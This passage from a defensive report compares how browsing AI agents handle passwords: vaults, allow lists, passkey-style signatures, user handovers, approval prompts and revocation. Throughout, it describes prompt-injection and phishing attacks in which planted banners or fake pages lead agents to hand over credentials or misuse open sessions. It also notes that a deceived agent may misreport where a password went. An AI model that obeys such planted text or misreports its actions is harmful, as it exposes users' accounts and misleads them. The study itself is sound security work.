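The designs so far differ in what controls the destination and in how far their makers have taken them:

| Design | What decides where the secret may go | Status |
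|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | The websites saved for the login, after the user's approval | Deployed on Macs |
| 1Password with Browserbase | The user's approval of each request | Early access from October 2025 |
| Browser Use, open-source version | An optional list of domains, otherwise the model | Deployed |
| Browser Use, cloud service | A list of hostnames for each secret | Deployed |
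| Anchor Browser | An optional list of domains, otherwise the model | Deployed |
| WebMASLab's Credential Manager | A model | Built for the experiment |
| Fake password replaced by the browser | The origin saved for the password | Prototype |
| CapSeal | The broker's policy for each action | Prototype |
| Corvic's vault | The host configured for the connector | Deployed, tested by its makers |

### Wrong entries and open sessions

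Software that enforces a list of approved sites will apply the list even where it is wrong or too broad. 1Password disclosed an overly broad list in its own browser extension, which accepted unlock requests from certain company hostnames. Some of these served marketing pages that the company had built on outside platforms. To exploit this, an attacker would first have had to break into one of those platforms, and the researcher who found the problem demonstrated it only in a test environment. Browser Use's rule that an entry covers all subdomains creates a similar risk when a company lets someone else run one of its subdomains.

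Users can also add an attacker's address to the approved list themselves. When the expected login does not appear, 1Password advises them to check that the website saved for it exactly matches the sign-in address, and to edit it if not. This is the right advice when a company has moved its login page, but following it on a fake page would make the extension fill in the password there every time. Users should get the new address from somewhere other than the page asking for the password.

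1Password states that its guarantees end once the agent has signed in, and that the agent's own safeguards then govern what it does in the account. Attacks that use a live session, like those on Gmail through Comet, would therefore still be possible.

### Passkeys and signatures tied to an origin

An attacker who sets up a false login page gets nothing useful from a user who logs in with a passkey. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays on the user's device, often in secure hardware, and the website keeps only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

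To log a user in, site *s* sends a challenge *c*, a random value for that login only. The user's device signs the challenge together with the origin of the page *w* that is asking. In simplified form, the signature is

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{k_s}(c,\ o(w))$$

where $k_s$ is the private key for site *s*. The site accepts the signature only if it fits the public key, *c* is the challenge it has just sent, and $o(w)$ is its own origin. The browser supplies $o(w)$, so neither the page nor the user can misstate it.

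The browser will not use the rail operator's key on another site, however closely that site resembles the operator's. Even if an attacker obtained a signature made on a false page, it would contain the false site's origin, so the operator would reject it. The attacker therefore couldn't log in by relaying the signature to the real site, as they could with a one-time code.

Passkeys don't suit agents that work alone, because each login requires a gesture from a person, such as a fingerprint scan. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents, mainly coding agents. A separate program, the authenticator, would keep a different hardware-protected key for each service. The software running the agent would take the origin from the live encrypted connection, as a browser does for a passkey. The model could request an action but not choose the origin that goes into the signature.

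A person would set limits in advance by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate would list the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, when the permission expires and which actions need fresh approval. To approve one of these actions, the person would sign that exact action on their phone or computer, so an attacker could not reuse the approval for anything else.

After login, the service in this design would issue a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. An agent deceived as in Header Heist could still upload the token, but the attacker could not use it from another machine.

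Ganesan judges that his design would have blocked three of five real incidents and limited the damage in the other two. In one of the five, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' computers, and hardware-held keys would have left nothing to copy. These are his own judgements, and he has not yet built a full version of the system, measured its performance or formally verified the protocol.

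Some attacks would work even against a faultless version. A planted instruction could still lead the agent to misuse a service that its mandate allows, and a signature would only confirm that the action came from the right agent. Malicious software with administrator rights could get the authenticator to sign, since most desktop systems cannot prove which program made a request. Services would also have to accept the new signatures, and any service that kept a password as a fallback would leave it exposed to the same fake login pages.

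The mandate also depends on people reading what they approve. Ganesan expects frequent requests to tire users, and leaves the question of how carefully users would check each one to future studies.

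## Asking the user and limiting what the agent can open

Controls that rely on the user work on today's websites, unlike signatures tied to an origin. The agent can hand the browser to the user to type the password, or ask the user for approval before a password manager fills it in. The user or developer can also limit what the agent can reach by keeping it logged out, restricting it to certain sites, or giving it an account with few permissions.

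### What five browsing agents do at a login form

These products change within weeks, so the table gives a date for each entry. The first four rows draw on OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* and Microsoft's *Browse with Copilot*. The last row relies on a news item, AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025).

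| Product | Date | Who enters the password | Can the model see it? | What the user is shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser (OpenAI) | November 2026 | The user, in a separate sign-in form | No | The site's address, a preview of the form and, if the user wants it, the live page |
| Auto browse in Chrome (Google) | August 2026 | Google Password Manager, with the user's permission, or the user | Not a saved password; Google does not address typed ones | A request to let Gemini sign in |
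| Claude in Chrome with 1Password (Anthropic) | July 2026 | 1Password, after the user approves | No | The saved login that Claude wants to use |
| Browse with Copilot in Edge (Microsoft) | August 2026 | The user, after taking control of the tab | Copilot takes no screenshots while the user has control | A request to take over |
| Comet (Perplexity) | November 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | A request for approval before Comet fills in a form |

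Before the user sees OpenAI's sign-in form, a second model checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing. By contrast, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* told users to sign in on the page itself, which ChatGPT can also see. The document did not explain whether the app hides what users type.

Google's permission lasts longer than 1Password's. Once the user agrees, Google adds the site to a list of places where Gemini may sign in automatically, and the site stays there until the user deletes it. 1Password asks again for each task and requires a biometric check such as a fingerprint. Google's method interrupts people less, but a careless approval stays in effect longer.

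When 1Password isn't used, Anthropic's documentation does not make clear whether Claude will refuse to enter a password, ask first, or enter it without asking. According to the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, dated November 2026, Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it enters potentially sensitive information, but the guide also describes a mode in which Claude never pauses to ask. Anthropic's safety advice from the same month lists entering sensitive data among the things Claude may not do at all.

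The evidence on Comet is older and less direct. AlternativeTo reported that an update made Comet ask for explicit approval before clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data. In the University of Washington's tests in early 2026, Comet typed text on request but not passwords. But in Guardio's test that March, it submitted credentials to a fake pet shop. Its behaviour therefore seems to depend on the version or the situation.

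Edge does not let Copilot use saved passwords but does let it use the browser's cookies, so the agent is already signed in wherever the user is. Google's auto browse also inherits the user's open sessions. In both browsers, an agent can therefore work inside an account without going through a login form or triggering the login approvals in the table.

### Taking over on a false page

Having the user take over the browser to enter a password keeps it from the model, but the page still receives it. If the page is fake, the attacker phishes the user in the ordinary way, and the agent appears to have endorsed the page, as in Guardio's test with a fake bank page.

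OpenAI's form preview gives little protection against this, because an attacker can copy a genuine form exactly. The page's address is better evidence if the user knows the right one. OpenAI's help page has no figures for how many false pages the checking model catches, and OpenAI warns that its safeguards do not eliminate every risk.

The separate sign-in form may also remove a protection people have when they log in themselves. The form belongs to ChatGPT, so a password manager on the user's own device would probably offer no saved password, whether the remote site is genuine or fake, and an empty field would no longer warn the user. A password manager inside the remote browser, as in 1Password's service for Browserbase, can avoid this by checking the remote page.

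A handover also has to work reliably. In August 2026, MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported that the reviewer could not get the feature to work in Safari on a Mac, and that sometimes the screen froze or the login panel did not appear. The reviewer was able to log in to a simple site on an iPhone. A user frustrated by such failures might paste the password into the chat, where the model can read it, although OpenAI tells people never to do this.

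A safer handover would start from an address the user had saved. If the agent needed a login for the rail operator, the software would open the operator's saved address before asking the user to type anything. The false fare page could still trigger the handover, but it would not receive the password.

### Prompts that users stop reading

Approval prompts protect a password only if the user reads them and recognises a false request. A user who read one prompt in five and spotted half of the false requests among those would stop only one false request in ten.

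People also learn to approve requests without reading them when nearly all are harmless. If a user received 20 requests a day and one in 5,000 was false, a false one would appear about every 250 days, and approving everything unread would cause no trouble until then.

In Claude's manual mode, the newer side panel requires the user to approve each action unless they allow the whole site. Comparing train fares might take dozens of actions, so a request to enter a password would appear among many requests to click or scroll.

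Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default in that panel. A separate program, called a classifier, compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that do not fit. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with this classifier and a screen for page content, no attacks in its current test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Without those safeguards, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded.

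These results favour checking actions automatically and asking the user less often, though they concern planted instructions. The classifier might catch a banner that demands a needless login, since the login would not match the user's request. It would be less likely to catch a fake bank page if the user had asked to log in to the bank, because entering the password would match the request. Anthropic reports no comparison between the classifier and users who read each prompt, so the test cannot show which method is safer.

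The companies' help pages give no figures for how often users refuse requests or approve harmful ones. In TechRadar's *I tried the new Claude in Chrome extension*, the reviewer did not have to supervise "even the password submissions" and worried about being logged in to an account without knowing it. One person's experience doesn't show how common this is. An experiment could measure approval fatigue by mixing a few false login requests with different numbers of genuine ones and counting how many false requests people approve.

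A user may also not answer. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that OpenAI's agent, since retired, could sometimes continue when the user gave no feedback. If a request involves a credential, software should treat silence as a refusal.

### What an approval prompt must show

A prompt that only asks "Allow sign-in?" gives the user no way to detect a false page. To help, it has to show facts that the attacker cannot write:

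| What to show | Where the software should get it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The true origin of the page, and of the form's destination if different | The browser | A lookalike site, or a form that sends data elsewhere |
| The account | The saved login | The wrong account, such as a work login for a personal purchase |
| The reason for the login | The agent, marked as its own claim | A pretext that the agent took from a banner |
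| The original request | The user's own words, unchanged | A login that the task did not call for |

In the train-fare example, the prompt would show the user's request for the cheapest train to Turin next to a request for the rail operator's password. It would also show that the page's hostname differs from the one saved for that login. Even a user who ignored the hostname might wonder why looking up a fare required an account.

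Existing products do parts of this. OpenAI shows the address, and 1Password shows the saved login with Claude's stated reason. Copilot may ask the user to approve a site that does not seem directly related to the task. 1Password's prompt also lets users search for a login that it did not suggest, so the extension's later check of the page's address still matters.

The agent must not be able to answer prompts meant for the user. A button inside the browser is a poor choice if the agent can click it, and a web page can also imitate it convincingly. A biometric check in a separate app avoids both problems.

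To guard against credential disclosure, a confirmation prompt has to appear before private data leaves its source, as LayerX recommended after its BioShocking test, or before the data reaches a new site. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT follows a similar rule, asking the user to verify the request if a site tool requests information from outside the current page. Google aims to ask the user before Gemini submits web forms, which would also cover a secret typed into an ordinary text box.

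### Browsing while logged out

A developer can also refuse to give an agent passwords, and an agent that never logs in has no session for a page to misuse. OpenAI took this approach when it launched ChatGPT's cloud browser. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that the browser worked only on public pages, accepted no credentials and stopped the task if a site required a login.

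OpenAI's examples show what the agent couldn't do under this restriction. In July, they included finding flights, checking restaurant availability and looking for an item in nearby shops. After OpenAI added sign-in the following month, the examples also included comparing plans in the user's utility account and updating records in accounting software, neither of which a logged-out agent can do.

Logged-out browsing also protects the user less if the agent has private data from elsewhere. The July version could use information from a connected email account to track a parcel. An attacker might have used a fake tracking page to request a code from the mailbox, even though the browser was not logged in to anything.

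For many tasks, the agent could start logged out and ask the user for access only when the public pages aren't enough. In the train-fare example, the agent would then pause at the overlay and could look for the fare elsewhere before requesting a password. This works only if the software, not the page, determines what counts as a good reason to log in.

### Lists of sites and accounts with few rights

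A block list can keep a deceived agent out of the user's bank or mailbox, but it cannot stop the agent from opening a phishing site that an attacker registered this morning. An allow list keeps the agent off the new phishing site, but it also blocks every useful site the user did not think to include. Someone who asks for the cheapest hotel may not know which sites the agent will need.

Companies have tried to make such lists less of a burden. On Edge's recommended setting, Copilot can use popular, commonly trusted sites without asking but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. This should catch many cloned login pages. It would help less against a planted post on a popular forum, where the attacker's text appears under a trusted address.

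Chrome can narrow the list of origins its agent may use to suit the task. Google describes gating functions that must approve each new origin and never read untrusted web content. Chrome also hides embedded pages from the model if their origins are unrelated to the task. If the gating worked as intended, the BioShocking puzzle could not have led the agent into a GitHub repository, because solving a puzzle does not require one. The gating can still be wrong about which origins are related.

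Chrome uses a fixed list of especially sensitive sites. According to 9to5Google, it asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites.

Commercial pressure tends to loosen these limits. An older guide, Anthropic's *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome*, said Claude could not access financial services. By November 2026, Claude could open financial sites with permission. By contrast, OpenAI offers some organisations Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that tightly limits how ChatGPT interacts with certain external systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* calls the setting deterministic, so it does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

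Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and Trail of Bits recommends a separate browser. Either one protects an account only until the user logs in to that account there. A separate account with fewer rights gives more protection. For example, a company could give its agent an account that can read invoices but cannot pay them, add users or create keys. An attacker who stole the account's password would have the same limits.

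*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes least-privilege permissions (only the access a task needs) among the basic components of an agent system. Business software often supports them, but many consumer sites offer only one kind of account, so a user who wants help with a shopping order may also have to give the agent access to saved cards and addresses.

### Limiting the damage after a leak

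A narrow, short-lived credential limits what a thief can do and for how long. If a user notices a theft after three days, a stolen one-hour token has already expired, while a stolen password still works. A short lifetime helps much less against an automated attack, which can use a one-time code or token within seconds.

Revocation, which cancels a credential before it expires, has to happen at the service that accepts it. Changing a setting in the agent is not enough:

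| What leaked | What stops further use | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Changing it at the service, and anywhere else the user used it, then ending all open sessions | Removing the agent's permission to sign in |
| One-time code | Ending any session the attacker opened with it | Waiting for the code to expire |
| Session token | Ending the session at the service | Deleting the agent's own cookies, since the attacker has a copy |
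| API key or SSH key | Cancelling the key wherever a service accepts it | Deleting the message or file that contained it |

Changing the agent's settings can help prevent another leak. OpenAI's cloud browser stays signed in for future tasks until the session expires, but clearing a site's data signs it out. Users of Google's auto browse can remove a site from the list of sites where Gemini may sign in. An attacker who has already entered an account may have changed its recovery address or created a new key, so the user should check for both after changing the password.

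The user needs a record of where each secret went to know which credential to revoke. A useful log would name the credential without storing its value, and give the time, the task, the true origin, the form's destination and the person who approved the request. The software should write these entries, not the agent, because a deceived agent may report that it signed in to the rail operator when it actually sent the password to an attacker.

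Current records contain only some of this. Chrome marks the sites Gemini visited in the browsing history, and Claude's extension keeps a history of permissions. Copilot saves screenshots with the conversation for up to 30 days. Businesses using OpenAI's retired agent had less complete records. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the compliance logs included conversations but not the agent's individual actions, so an investigator could have read the user's request without seeing which form received the password.

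Attackers can also steal secrets from logs, particularly if the logs contain screenshots. Qi and colleagues recommend tamper-evident records, which reveal later changes, and removing personal information where necessary. A leaked credential is harder to log than a login because the software may not recognise a key inside an ordinary message. A record of every destination that received data would at least narrow down where a credential could have gone, and might save the user from replacing every password the agent could read.
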